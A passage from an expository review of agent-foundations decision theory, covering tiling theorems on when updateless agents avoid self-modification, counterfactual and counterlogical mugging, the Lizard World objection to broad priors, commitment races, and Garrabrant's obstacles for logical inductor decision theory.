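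Any theorem of this kind has to assume that the problem is fair. Demski and colleagues' version, Policy Fairness, is that two policies with the same effective behaviour have the same expected utility. It excludes a sponsor who pays the robot for soldering its circuits but not for behaving the same way without soldering them.

Their Theorem 1 is that, given Policy Fairness, UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy. UDT 1.1 compares whole policies, and any policy that involves self-modification has an effective version that is worth just as much without self-modifying. The robot can get 8 by soldering or by choosing to go north and recharge. It might be indifferent between the two, so the theorem does not guarantee that it will leave its circuits alone.

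Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because the agent chooses its morning and evening responses in a single calculation, so it never has to trust a later decision. Theorem 1 therefore does little to meet the demand behind the Vingean principle.

UDT 1.0 evaluates each response separately, so an agent that follows it still has to trust its future decisions. It can also have good reason to modify itself. In the game with red and green buttons, an agent that expected to press red on both turns would get $5. If it could press green on its first turn and force itself to press green on its second, it would get $10. It would prefer to do this, which would make it more like an agent that follows UDT 1.1.

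Theorem 2 excludes such cases by assuming Policy Coordination. Under this assumption, if some policy is at least as good as the agent's actual one, each response in it must look at least as good as the agent's actual response when the agent considers that response alone. The button game violates this assumption because green belongs to the best policy but can look worse than red on a single turn.

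To prove this, suppose UDT 1.0 strictly prefers a self-modifying act at some observation, so its actual policy includes that act. Policy Fairness implies that the effective version of the policy is worth the same. Policy Coordination then implies that the response the effective version prescribes at this observation must look at least as good as the self-modifying act. But that response modifies nothing, so the agent cannot strictly prefer the self-modifying act, which contradicts the assumption.

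Demski and colleagues criticize their own theorem for deriving the agent's trust almost directly from the assumption that its decisions fit together well. The agent trusts itself without having to consider how it makes decisions.

### Reasoning about a later choice

Theorem 3 reaches the same conclusion for UDT 1.0 but replaces Policy Fairness and Policy Coordination with five narrower assumptions:

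- Limited Self-Modification: a self-modifying act changes the response to exactly one other observation, and the response it forces is not itself self-modifying.
- Fine-Grained Fairness: a self-modifying act is worth the same as its harmless counterpart together with the response it would have forced.
- Faith in Joint Argmax: the agent expects to do at least as well by leaving itself to find the other half of the best pair of responses as it would if it already knew which response that was. (The argmax is the option with the highest value.)
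- Action Coordination: the agent is certain that the response that looks best at the other observation, considered alone, also belongs to the best pair.
- Knowledge of Decision Procedure: the agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0, though it need not know which acts UDT 1.0 will select.

V(a) is the expected utility, under the prior, of responding to the morning observation with a, and V(a, b) is the expected utility of also responding to the evening observation with b. The act m is a self-modifying act in the morning, m̂ is its harmless counterpart, and f is the evening response that m forces. The maxima below range over morning acts a that modify nothing.

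1. V(m) = V(m̂, f)
2. V(m̂, f) ≤ highest V(a, f)
3. highest V(a, f) ≤ highest V(a, b), over all pairs
4. highest V(a, b) ≤ highest V(a, whichever evening response belongs to the best pair)
5. highest V(a, whichever evening response belongs to the best pair) = highest V(a, whichever evening response looks best alone)
6. highest V(a, whichever evening response looks best alone) = highest V(a)

The first line follows from Fine-Grained Fairness. Limited Self-Modification ensures that there is only one forced response to consider. The second and third lines hold because the agent maximizes over options that include m̂ and f, so the best options are at least as good as these.

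In the fourth line, the agent stops considering a particular evening response, such as recharging, and considers "whichever response is best" instead. By Faith in Joint Argmax, it expects to lose nothing by this. Action Coordination then lets it replace the evening half of the best pair with the response it would choose by considering only the evening. By Knowledge of Decision Procedure, the agent is already certain that it will choose that response, so supposing this adds nothing. The final value is therefore that of choosing a morning act without also choosing an evening response, and the agent cannot do better by choosing m.

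In the robot's case, going north and forcing itself to recharge is worth 8. Recharging is better than working whichever route the robot takes, so Action Coordination holds. If the robot trusts itself to recharge, going north without forcing itself is also worth 8, so it has no reason to solder.

Now suppose the robot knows it will choose in the evening using UDT 1.0 but has not worked out what it will choose. It has a credence of 0.75 that it will recharge.

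V(go north) = 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 5 = 7.25

Soldering is then worth 0.75 more to the robot than leaving itself alone. With only four combinations, the robot could remove its doubt by comparing a few numbers. An agent with millions of options might not be able to make the comparison in advance, which would give it a reason to bind itself. Faith in Joint Argmax rules out this kind of doubt.

Demski and colleagues consider the assumption rather strong for this reason. They compare it to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing what the move is. A chess player may know that she will choose the best move she can find without knowing whether she will find one that wins. They conclude that the assumption almost violates the Vingean principle. The agent does not need to predict its later act, but it must estimate that act's value as well as if it could predict the act.

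Action Coordination is also a substantial assumption, though it is weaker than the one in an earlier version of the theorem. The earlier version required that learning how the agent responds in one situation never change which act is best in another. The button game always violates that condition, because pressing red becomes better once the agent learns that it pressed red on the other turn. An agent that was confident enough that it would press green on both turns could still satisfy Action Coordination, since green would look best on each turn and would also be part of the best pair of acts.

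Demski and colleagues present all these results as preliminary sketches and call the limits on self-modification severe. They expect that a better theorem could allow a single act to change many responses, but they think some limits will remain for agents that learn. If a modification changed an agent permanently, no finite period of observation would reveal all its effects. They also note that the proof requires the agent to have expectations about its own expectations. Paul Christiano and colleagues developed a way for an agent to reason about its own probabilities without contradiction, but no agent could do this in practice.

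The theorem improves on Theorem 2 because the agent now reaches its conclusion by thinking about the procedure it will use. But the theorem's most important premise is that the agent expects this procedure to succeed. A pilot who expected to have hypoxia would not accept that premise about her own reasoning, and would be wise to make some decisions before take-off.

### Agents that learn to trust themselves

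A logical inductor is a more realistic model of an agent that has not finished its calculations. An earlier result shows that such agents have restricted trust in their own choices. Each day the agent chooses 0 or 1, whichever has the higher expected utility by that day's prices. Its total utility depends on the infinite sequence of its choices. On any day, it could instead let another efficient program choose for it for a fixed number of days, c, and then resume control.

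Given one further assumption, the agent eventually expects to do at least as well by keeping control, apart from an error that tends to 0. Later choices usually affect total utility less, so the theorem rescales utility each day to keep their effects from becoming negligible. The proof extends the agent's trust one day at a time. The agent prefers its own choice for today because it selects the act with the higher expected utility. It also foresees that it will do the same tomorrow, and it defers to tomorrow's prices about what will be best then. Repeating this argument covers all c days.

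The further assumption is that the agent comes to value "whatever I choose today" as highly as the particular act it will choose, even if its recent choices had been different. This assumption plays much the same role as Faith in Joint Argmax. It fails in an environment that simulates the agent and penalises whichever act it selects, because the agent values "whatever I choose" at 0 there but may value each of the two acts at 0.5.

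The number of days has to stay fixed because each possible recent history needs its own condition. Ten days of choices have 1,024 possible histories. If the period grew, the number of conditions would grow too, and the inductor is not guaranteed to ever satisfy all of them closely enough at once. Similarly, a swimmer may be sure that anyone who kept swimming would reach a distant island, but stay ashore because a small doubt about each stroke adds up over a long crossing.

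The theorem also applies only to rival programs that do not base their choices on the inductor's own prices. The agent can work out what such a program will do, so the theorem does not address trust in another agent as complex as itself. Because utility depends only on which acts occur, the theorem also does not cover cases in which someone predicts the agent's choices, which are the cases that motivate UDT. An agent of this kind would learn to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

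The 2026 note *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* tries to weaken the assumption behind Theorem 3 for agents that learn. The note is unsigned and shows no sign of peer review. It appears on the website of a mathematics PhD student, identified there only as Ed, who works on AI alignment and quantitative finance.

Its first step is a simple extension of the earlier proof. Suppose the agent expects to do at most ε worse by leaving the later choice to itself than by knowing the best response. If the other assumptions hold exactly, its preference for modifying itself is also at most ε. The only change to the proof is a loss of up to ε in the fourth line, which no later line increases. The robot that was 75 percent confident of recharging preferred to solder by 0.75, which is also the expected loss from its doubt.

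The note then claims that ε tends to 0 on average for an agent that repeatedly faces the same kind of decision and satisfies Oesterheld and colleagues' conditions for bounded inductive rationality. For each pair of responses, one hypothesis recommends that pair and promises slightly less than it is worth. If the rewards from each pair reflect its true value, the conditions ensure that the agent's average reward approaches that of the best pair.

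The other steps in the proof of Theorem 3 can also introduce errors, and removing them requires further conditions. In one version of the note's argument, the agent's response to one observation must not be evidence about its response to the other, and some response must be best whatever the agent does elsewhere. In another, the agent commits to trying every pair of responses infinitely often but increasingly rarely. It can learn the value of irreversible modifications without carrying them out, because Fine-Grained Fairness allows it to try the harmless counterpart with the forced response instead. An agent that faces the decision only once cannot use this method.

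Even if the proofs are correct, the result is weaker than it may seem. The agent in the learning theorem estimates the value of each pair and selects the best one, so it already coordinates its responses much as UDT 1.1 would. An average error of 0 also allows the agent to strongly prefer modifying itself on some occasions, as long as these become rare enough. A single permanent modification on one of those occasions could remove the property the designer wanted to preserve.

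### Whether an agent needs to endorse itself

Work on tiling began when some researchers thought an advanced AI system might understand its own source code and rewrite it repeatedly. Such a system would need a reason to trust the programs it wrote, even though it could not predict everything they would do. Some alignment researchers now doubt that this is the case to worry about. Modern AI systems contain a huge number of parameters that nobody fully understands. To build a more capable successor, such a system would probably train a new neural network and test it, much as human engineers do.

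On this view, uncertainty about a neural network is like a neuroscientist's uncertainty about a brain. Even with a complete recording of someone's brain activity, she might not have time to analyse all of it, and might have to predict the person's behaviour from a few general features. She could still improve her predictions by doing experiments, without a special theory of computational uncertainty. People would still have to build the first trustworthy system more capable than themselves, but if they managed to, that system might use similar methods to build the next.

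Other critics point out that people make plans and predict their own behaviour without having solved the problem Löb's theorem raises. A designer might also keep part of an agent's learning algorithm fixed, so the agent never has to decide whether to change it.

Demski and colleagues accept that their theorems are far from giving practical advice. They want to know when any agent, not only a program that rewrites itself, has good reason not to change another's decisions. The question also applies to people deciding whether to rely on an AI system, and to an AI system that should let people correct it or shut it down. The criticism of self-rewriting programs does not affect these uses, but the existing theorems mostly concern an agent whose later decisions use the same rule and prior as its earlier ones.

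They also treat tiling as a test of rationality, but passing it is weak evidence that an agent decides well. All three theorems compare expected utilities under the agent's own prior, and none requires that prior to be reasonable. An updateless agent with an absurd prior could satisfy every assumption and have no reason to change itself, even after observations that would lead most people to reconsider.

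## Why an updateless agent may fail to learn

An agent that conditionalizes can often hope to recover from an absurd prior before it does lasting harm, because enough evidence will outweigh many bad starting points. An agent that follows updateless decision theory (UDT) keeps using its original prior, so observations help it only if responding to them sensibly is the best policy under that prior. Dai's program with the urn predicted the next ball just as conditionalization would, but that agreement depends on how the branches of the prior are connected.

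### When UDT acts as if it had updated

Suppose an agent is considering whether to respond to observation o₁ with act a. Her expected utility by the prior is a sum with one term for each observation she might make:

V(a) = sum over o of Cr(o | a) × V(a, o)

Cr(o | a) is the prior probability that she observes o, given that she would respond to o₁ with a. V(a, o) is her expected utility in the branch where she observes o. Demski and colleagues use this sum to explain when UDT behaves like a theory that updates. It does so if two conditions hold, at least approximately:

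- Her response to o₁ makes no difference to her expected utility in the other branches.
- Her response to o₁ makes no difference to the probability of any branch.

Under these conditions, her choice can change only the V(a, o₁) part of the sum. The act with the highest value by the prior is therefore the one an evidential decision theorist would choose after seeing o₁. Most everyday decisions are like this. For example, whether Ann takes an umbrella when it rains has no effect on how well her day would have gone if it had been sunny.

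The counterfactual mugging violates the first condition, because being willing to pay on tails raises the value of the heads branch from nothing to $10,000. The case of the honest researcher investigating a scandal violates the second, because he is far more likely to send his message to a system that would pay. Demski and colleagues note that Dai observed similar conditions in 2009.

### A mugging with sample flips

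An agent can respond to some of her evidence as an updating agent would while refusing to update on the rest. Demski and colleagues show this with a coin of unknown bias. Suppose Ann's prior is uniform over the coin's possible biases, and Omega lets her watch n sample flips before the toss that counts. If t of them land tails, the probability that the next toss lands tails is (t + 1) / (n + 2), which is Carnap's method with λ = 2.

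In one version of the game, Omega decides what to pay on heads by working out what Ann would do on tails after seeing the same sample. Her response to one sample then has no effect on what happens after any other, so she can evaluate each sample separately. If q is the probability of tails given the sample she saw, then

Value of being someone who pays after this sample = (1 − q) × $10,000 − q × $100

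This is positive if q is below 100/101, or about 0.990.

| Sample flips | Probability of tails on the toss that counts | Value of paying |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | $4,950 |
| 8 tails in 10 | 3/4 | $2,425 |
| 99 tails in 99 | 100/101 | $0 |
| 150 tails in 150 | 151/152 | −$34 |

Ann therefore pays after most samples but refuses after 150 tails in a row. She has learned about the coin's bias from the sample, but she still does not update on the final toss. If she did, she would refuse whenever she saw tails.

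In another version, Omega considers every sample Ann might have seen. If the final toss lands heads, it pays her $10,000 with a probability equal to her prior chance of seeing a sample after which she would pay. She should now pay no matter what the sample shows. Her prior chance of seeing 150 tails in 150 flips is 1/151. Refusing after that sample would lower her expected winnings by 1/151 × $5,000, or about $33, and her expected payments by about 66 cents.

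So UDT takes the sample into account when Omega does, and otherwise treats the coin as fair. This is the right policy by Ann's prior in both versions, but she has to know which version she is playing, and her prior has to describe the game correctly.

### Paying every week for one toss

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, a 2024 essay by Abram Demski, describes a mugging that repeats every week forever. Omega tosses a fair coin once, and it lands tails. Omega asks Ann for $100, and she pays. A week later Omega comes back, explains that it is using the same toss, and asks for another $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given her $10,000 for every week in which she would have paid on tails.

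Suppose Ann can afford the payments, values each dollar equally, and discounts later weeks so that the total is finite. By her prior, being someone who pays in any given week is worth $4,950 before discounting. This is true of every week, so if Ann follows UDT, she never stops paying. After a hundred weeks she has paid $10,000 for the sake of a branch she has known all along is not real.

Demski expects many readers who would pay the first time to have doubts by then. But the example may not persuade anyone who is still happy to pay, because it is much like a single mugging in which Omega asks for a regular payment instead of a lump sum. Ann gets no new information about the coin after the first week. She knows the result and would use it in any separate bet on the coin, but she never lets it affect how she responds to Omega. Whether she has learned how the coin landed therefore depends on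 what learning means. She has if it only requires having accurate information and using it in separate bets, but not if it also requires her to stop making sacrifices for possibilities she has ruled out.

### Lizard World

Anyone who says that UDT recommends paying Omega assumes that the agent's prior matches the problem description. Demski points out that a real agent would have to learn what problem it faced. It would begin with a broad prior, gather evidence, and become confident that Omega was honest and the coin fair. That might be enough for an updating agent, but a UDT agent's prior must also contain nothing else that would change how it should respond to Omega.

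Demski's example of such an interfering possibility is Lizard World. Suppose Ann has prior credence c that she will find herself on a planet of lizards instead of on Earth. The lizards like updating for its own sake. They will give her a large reward R if her policy is the one an updating agent would follow, including in situations that arise only on Earth. (They make an exception for her response to their own offer, which is a kind of counterfactual mugging.) Suppose also that she will meet Omega if she is on Earth.

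Value of being someone who pays Omega = (1 − c) × $4,950

Value of being someone who refuses = c × R

She should refuse if R is more than $4,950 × (1 − c) / c.

| Prior credence in Lizard World | Reward above which she refuses Omega |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | $4,950 |
| 0.001 | $4,945,050 |
| 0.000001 | About $4.95 billion |

Ann's observations cannot change this. Even if she has lived on Earth for fifty years and is certain that she will never meet a lizard, the calculation uses her credence from before she knew either fact. No-mega, who pays people for refusing Omega, causes the same problem for a single decision. But the lizards reward a general way of choosing, so they can affect every decision in which UDT and an updating theory disagree.

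An agent can learn that a hypothesis is true only if its prior gives that hypothesis some probability. An agent that has to learn about an unfamiliar world therefore needs a broad prior, so Ann can't start with a narrow one that excludes the lizards. A standard example of a broad prior is the Solomonoff prior, which gives some probability to every hypothesis that a computer program can express, and more to those with shorter programs. Demski notes that this prior gives many bizarre worlds a probability too large to ignore.

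For every bizarre world that rewards refusing, there may be another that rewards paying, but their effects cancel only if the rewards balance fairly exactly. Suppose Ann gives each kind of world a credence of 0.001. If one offers $10 million for refusing and the other offers $9 million for paying, together they favor refusing by only $1,000 in expected value, and she still pays Omega. If the second offers only $4 million, they favor refusing by $6,000, and she refuses. A designer who has not checked the prior for such imbalances has no reason to expect them all to be small. Possibilities the agent has ruled out might therefore determine what it does in many situations, though this does not show that a UDT agent with a broad prior never learns anything.

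Bayesians who update also have trouble with strange hypotheses. Someone might start with a high credence that a god who never intervenes in this life will reward her in the next for not eating apples. She might then avoid apples all her life, because nothing she observes on Earth will count against this hypothesis. By contrast, the Lizard World hypothesis implies that she will see lizards, so an updating agent discards it as soon as she finds herself on Earth. A UDT agent has trouble with both kinds of hypothesis, because even a refuted one can go on influencing her.

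### Whether the prior's reasons are good ones

In Demski's essay, an imaginary opponent argues that none of this is a fault. In the opponent's view, a UDT agent departs from the best choice for its own branch only when it has a good reason under its prior, such as the chance of $10,000 on heads. A rule that made it ignore such reasons would make it do worse by its own estimate. The opponent adds that an agent has no choice but to trust its prior, which is the most accurate description of reality it can give.

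Demski replies that a reason supplied by the prior need not be good. Philosophers describing a decision problem stipulate a sensible prior, for example by saying that Omega's coin is fair. A broad prior may not be sensible, and Ann's only reason for obeying the lizards is that she once gave them some credence.

The opponent then appeals to work by Ben Levinstein. If an agent evaluates possible beliefs by how useful they would be in the decisions she expects to face, the resulting measure tends to be a proper scoring rule, so she will rate her own beliefs above the alternatives. Demski answers that this applies only to alternatives she can write out in full. Alice can think Bob's beliefs are more accurate than hers because he has seen more, even though she does not know what they are. She can think the same about the beliefs she will have next year.

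The opponent agrees but says that Alice can treat those beliefs as one more observation. Her current policy can specify how to act on whatever Bob tells her, so she never needs to replace her prior. This is right in principle, but the policy that looks best from her prior may be to refuse Omega even after Bob gives her excellent evidence that there are no lizards.

The opponent's last argument is that updating is unstable, because an agent that updates will sometimes want to turn itself into one that does not, as Ann would before Omega's toss. Demski replied in 2024 that he knew of no theorem showing that UDT avoids a similar problem, and that an agent with a broad prior would probably modify itself out of ignorance. The tiling theorems he and his colleagues published in 2025 fill part of this gap, but they would apply even to an agent with an absurd prior.

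The opponent is right that Ann cannot use her own prior to condemn it. But a designer who has to choose an agent's prior, or a person who is not sure what her own prior was, cannot assume that every reason based on the prior is worth acting on.

*Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* (2025) develops the designer's side of this argument. It suggests that people who start from reasonable priors and update on their experience will eventually agree in practice, so a mistaken prior need not matter for long. An updateless agent loses this protection and may follow a bad strategy forever. The post also reports that updateless decision theorists disagree about which prior the agent should use. On the most extreme view, the agent should honour commitments it would have made before it existed, in case somebody examined its code when deciding whether to create it. It would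 then have to choose as if it knew nothing about the universe beyond what pure reason can establish.

A later starting point would be safer, because the prior could include some basic facts. If Ann's prior dated from her tenth birthday, it would already rule out Lizard World. But including a fact means updating on it, so she gives up any advantage she could have gained by not doing so. If her prior dated from after Omega's toss, she would refuse to pay.

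### What an agent gives up by learning

This conflict also arises in cases without Omega. Economists distinguish two requirements on choices over time. As Spyros Galanis explains, dynamic consistency requires a plan to remain optimal in every later period, however the agent's information changes. Consequentialism, which here is not the ethical theory, requires the agent's preferences after learning something not to depend on events that did not occur. An agent who maximizes expected utility and conditionalizes normally meets both requirements, but in the mugging Ann has to give up one. If she pays, her choice depends on a heads branch that never happened, and if she refuses, she abandons the plan that was best before the toss.

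Critics of updatelessness argue that this trade-off is common when agents try to predict one another. Their example is the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. Suppose a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 10, a driver who swerves gets 0, and each gets −100 if they crash. If Ann plans to watch Ben and respond in whatever way is best for her, she will never crash. But if Ben can predict this, he will go straight, knowing that she will swerve.

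She might do better to go straight whatever she sees, since Ben may then be the one who backs down. If her prior credence that he would do so is 0.95, this policy is worth

0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5

while her flexible policy is worth 0. So she adopts the inflexible one. If Ben has a similar prior and reasons in the same way, he adopts it too. Each then sees the other coming straight ahead, each ignores this because their policy requires it, and they crash. Critics call the underlying problem a commitment race, because each side has a reason to commit itself before it learns, or even thinks, too much about the other.

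Defenders of updatelessness reject this description of their view. They say that an updateless agent does not fear information or need to stay ignorant. For such an agent, learning just means responding to new information as its earlier self would have wanted it to in that branch. It can therefore look at Omega's coin and still benefit from being someone who pays, whereas an updating agent has reason to avoid seeing the coin. Defenders add that having information should never leave a rational agent worse off, unless someone else perversely punishes the agent for having it and is left worse off too.

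Good's theorem says that free information never lowers an agent's expected utility. It fails in counterfactual mugging for an agent who updates. A UDT agent, however, can always choose a policy that ignores what it sees, so by its own prior it expects to lose nothing by looking, provided that nobody treats it differently for having looked.

Critics accept that an updateless agent may observe everything, but they object that its prior must settle in advance which observations can affect its actions, and the prior can get this wrong. If Ann lets her driving depend on what Ben does, she can avoid a crash, but he can exploit her. If she ignores what he does, he can't exploit her, but she may crash. Critics argue that no rule for choosing between these policies works whatever the agent believes, so agents with different priors may choose policies that lead to a bad outcome when combined.

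Defenders can answer that sensible agents would find something better than going straight. The drivers could agree to let a coin decide who swerves, which would be worth 5 to each of them. If Ben insisted on going straight instead, Ann could go straight with a probability of 5 percent. His insistence would then be worth

0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5

which is less than the 5 he would get from the coin. So she could make bullying unprofitable without always going straight herself. But this deters Ben only if he expects it. He may have a prior on which she will probably give in, or he may think that a fair arrangement would favour him and plan to punish anyone who offers less. Ann's policy is a good one if her opponents are likely to understand it, and whether they are likely to is another thing that her prior has to get right.

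It is also unclear which kind of agent would do better over a long period. Someone who repeatedly stakes all her money on favourable bets has the highest expected wealth, but she will almost certainly go broke. An updateless agent that stakes everything on its prior may similarly gain a great deal in a few worlds and lose badly in the rest. An updating agent avoids the worst conflicts with other agents, but they may exploit it until it has little left.

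### Using information only when it helps

An agent might seem able to avoid the trade-off by learning everything it can and then deciding which information to use. For example, Ann does not have to act on the result of the toss just because she knows it.

She still needs some way of deciding whether to use the coin's result. If she decides using everything she now knows, including that the coin landed tails, ignoring the result would cost her $100 and gain her nothing, so she uses it and refuses to pay. Omega can predict this as easily as an ordinary refusal. If she decides by her prior instead, ignoring the result is worth $4,950 in expectation, so she ignores it and pays. This is UDT, and it leaves her with any mistakes her prior contains. Adding a further rule for when to trust the first rule raises the same choice. If the further rule depends on what she has learned, others can exploit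 that dependence, and if it does not, she is being updateless about it.

The proposal works when she can foresee what she will need the information for. Suppose she knows that Omega may ask her for $100, that a quiz host may ask her how the coin landed, and that nobody else will care about the result. She can plan to use the result when she answers the host and ignore it when she answers Omega. UDT will easily find this policy because her prior includes both situations. Usually, though, people do not know in advance which situations they will face or which facts will matter in them.

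A more modest version would have the agent check whether it expects any free information to make it worse off. If it did, it would know that it was going to misuse that information, and it could commit itself to responding better. This would correct many mistakes of the kind that updating agents make in the mugging, but it would not detect the mistake in Lizard World. A UDT agent whose prior includes the lizards does not expect to lose by learning that it is on Earth, since it already plans to refuse Omega there.

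Critics accept that the trade-off might matter little in practice. An agent could notice that learning about certain subjects almost never exposes it to exploitation, and learn about those freely. The critics claim that no procedure can separate safe from harmful information for every possible prior, but one might still work well enough for the priors that people or machines are likely to have.

### The comparison with traps

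Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on learning theory for AI, says in a comment on Demski's essay that an agent cannot both learn and stay perfectly faithful to its prior. She says learning eventually requires the agent to move to something like updated beliefs, which it cannot do while it stays tied to a counterfactual world forever. She compares this to the problem of traps, which are changes that an agent can never reverse. An agent that is careful about traps has to rely on its prior, so it will miss some opportunities that it could have discovered only by taking a risk.

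Suppose Ann finds an unfamiliar kind of mushroom. If it is safe, being able to eat it will be worth 1,000 to her over her lifetime. If it is deadly, eating it will be worth −1,000,000. Her credence that it is deadly is 0.01, and she can find out only by eating it.

Value of trying it = 0.99 × 1,000 − 0.01 × 1,000,000 = −9,010

A forager is right not to try a mushroom that might be deadly, but if it is safe, she will never know. No learning method can guarantee that she will discover every good mushroom without risking a deadly one. Theorists who want to prove that an agent will learn to act well therefore often assume that its environment contains no traps. They do not believe this is true of the real world, but they could prove very little without assuming it.

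Demski suggests treating lasting connections between branches in the same way. If Ann's actions on Earth can affect her reward in Lizard World forever, UDT may never let her act on what she has learned about Earth. A theorist could assume that such connections are limited and study how a UDT agent learns when they are. Demski's imaginary opponent objects that an agent with this assumption built into its prior would be deluded unless the connections really are limited. Demski concedes, at least for the sake of argument, that reality does not rule out endless muggings or lizard worlds. He also suggests that an agent with limited computing power can believe in only finitely many such connections at a time, so some limit might hold without being assumed.

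The comparison supports using such an assumption in a theorem, but evidence can resolve only the mushroom problem. Ann avoids the mushroom because she does not know whether it is safe, and she would eat it if a botanist she trusted told her it was. In Lizard World, she already knows everything relevant about where she is. Even if she had conclusive proof that the lizards do not exist, UDT would still require her to do what they wanted.

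## Updatelessness about the results of computation

Updatelessness is harder to accept when the branch that Ann has ruled out could never have happened. Lizard World is possible, and heads was possible before Omega tossed the coin. Suppose Omega uses the 10,000th decimal digit of pi instead. If the digit is even, Omega asks Ann for $100. If it is odd, Omega pays her $10,000 if she would have paid had it been even. The digit is an 8, so Omega asks for the money. *Doubts about Updatelessness*, which grew out of a discussion with Demski, calls this problem counterlogical mugging.

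Before Ann calculates the digit, her credence that it is odd is 1/2, so being someone who pays seems to be worth $4,950, as it was with the coin. After she calculates it, she knows that she could not have won the $10,000 in any consistent world.

### The case for paying

*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* argues for paying by asking what program Ann would write. Suppose she can't calculate the digit today, but her program will meet Omega tomorrow with enough computing power to calculate it, and she will keep the program's winnings. Her only decision is whether the program pays when asked, which amounts to accepting or refusing a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. If she treats unknown digits like coin tosses, as Oesterheld and colleagues' agents learn to do with digits they cannot predict, she should write a program that pays even when it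 has a proof that the digit is even.

The program may find that proof as obvious as 2 + 2 = 4, and paying would then mean giving up $100 for the sake of a world in which 2 + 2 = 5. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2013) describes a conflict between a "stupid" agent, which can't calculate the digit and should pay, and a "smart" one, which finds the digit obvious and should refuse. But a stupid agent that had to write a smart one would make it pay. So an agent that expects to refuse after calculating has reason to replace itself beforehand with one that will pay. The notes suggest that the agent should still calculate the digit when offered an ordinary bet on it.

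### Supposing that a digit were different

Omega can find out what Ann would do on tails by running her program with "tails" as the input. But she computes the digit of pi herself rather than receiving it as input. Suppose the digit is odd, and Omega wants to know whether she would have paid if it had been even and she had checked. Checking would have shown her that it was odd. One reader of *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* concluded that the problem is not well defined. Soares and Fallenstein call suppositions like this counterpossibles and think a decision theory for agents that are part of their environment needs an account of them.

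Omega could run Ann's program and replace the result of her calculation with a false one. This answers the question but changes the problem. If Ann knows that Omega does this, calculating that the digit is even no longer proves that it is, because she might be the version Omega is deceiving. She could then have a reason to pay even if she doesn't care about impossible worlds.

Another reader suggested that Omega compare the lengths of proofs. If the digit is odd, then "if the digit is even, Ann pays" and "if the digit is even, Ann refuses" are both provable, since anything follows from a contradiction. Omega could go by the one with the shorter proof. Normally, a proof that uses Ann's program will be shorter than one that first calculates thousands of digits to reach the contradiction. But if there were a very short proof that the digit is odd, the proof from the contradiction might be the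 shorter one, and Ann could lose $10,000 for a reason unrelated to how she behaves.

Even with a satisfactory account of the impossible branch, Ann would have to decide how much weight to give it. Garrabrant's example in *The Many Counterfactuals of Counterfactual Mugging* uses the first digit of 2^(2^(2^(2^2))), a number with nearly 20,000 digits. Omega asks for $10 if the first digit is even. If it is odd, Omega pays $9 to anyone who would have paid the $10. Ann knows that the first digit is 2. Garrabrant takes the weights from Benford's law, which describes how often each first digit occurs in many collections of numbers and gives even digits a probability of 39.11 percent.

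Value of being someone who pays = 0.6089 × $9 − 0.3911 × $10 = about $1.57

If she gave the two branches equal weight, paying would lose 50 cents on average. She cannot get the weights from either branch, because the digit is certain within each one. She has to ask what she would have believed if she had not known the digit, which depends on what other numbers she thinks Omega might have used.

UDT would normally take these weights from the prior. But Demski and colleagues call the prior of an agent with computational uncertainty "terrible", because a logical inductor's early credences can be almost anything. If Ann's first credence that the digit of pi was odd were 0.001, she would value paying at 0.001 × $10,000 − 0.999 × $100, or −$89.90. She would refuse to pay because of an arbitrary starting credence. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* suggests running the inductor briefly before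 choosing a policy, but someone has to decide how long to run it.

### Garrabrant's two obstacles

Garrabrant describes two further problems in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*. The first arises even when the choice is easy. Each day, an agent takes either $5 or $10, and its utility is the amount it takes. The agent uses a logical inductor to estimate its utility given each act, then takes the act with the higher estimate. It should learn to take the $10, but Garrabrant shows that with some logical inductors it takes the $5 every time.

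Suppose one trader has most of the money in the market. It bets that the agent's utility will be 5 if the agent takes the $5 and 0 if the agent takes the $10. Each bet is void if the agent doesn't take that option. No other trader has enough money to change the prices much, so the agent takes the $5. The trader's first bet was correct and its second is void, so it loses nothing and can do the same the next day. The agent never finds out that the $10 was better, because it can't observe the results of options it doesn't take.

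Setting a minimum market probability for taking the $10 would not help, since the trader loses nothing on a void bet. The agent has to actually take the $10 sometimes. In this simple case, a suitable inductor could also avoid the mistake by giving probability 1 to everything it had already proved. The problem is more serious when the agent can't prove what its actions would lead to and has to generalise from experience.

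An agent could explore by taking each act on a small, hard-to-predict fraction of days, and so learn to take the $10 on nearly all other days. But some acts are too dangerous to try even once, and the agent can learn the wrong policy from exploring. For example, suppose a predictor with the same information as the agent pays it $100 times the predictor's credence that it will take the $5 that day. If the agent nearly always takes the $5, it gets about $105 a day. On days when it explores by taking the $10, it gets about $110, because the predictor did not foresee this. The agent therefore learns to take the $10, the predictor learns to expect this, and the agent ends up with little more than $10 a day. Bell and colleagues' persistent experimenters learned to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem for the same reason.

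A more powerful predictor could foresee when the agent would explore. Garrabrant's second obstacle involves such a predictor, but the agent knows one bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, that the predictor does not. When the bit is 1, the agent gets a large reward, say $100, if the predictor expects that the agent would take the $5 if the bit were 0.

| Policy | Bit is 0 | Bit is 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
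| Always take the $10 | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Take the $5 on 0 and the $10 on 1 | $5 | $110 | $57.50 |

An agent that uses what it knows always takes the $10. When the bit is 1, it can no longer affect what it would have done had the bit been 0, and when the bit is 0, it has no reward to win. Before it learned the bit, it would have preferred to commit to taking the $5 if the bit was 0.

Garrabrant thinks such situations are common. A person with no secret may still refuse to answer a question, so that her refusal reveals nothing when she does have one. She accepts some awkwardness in one branch to protect herself in another. Poker players do something similar when they bluff.

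UDT 1.1 would solve the problem for an agent with a Bayesian prior, but Garrabrant knew of no way to apply it to a logical inductor. A logical inductor's credences do not change by conditionalization, so there is no suitable prior to go back to.

### The attempt with universal inductors

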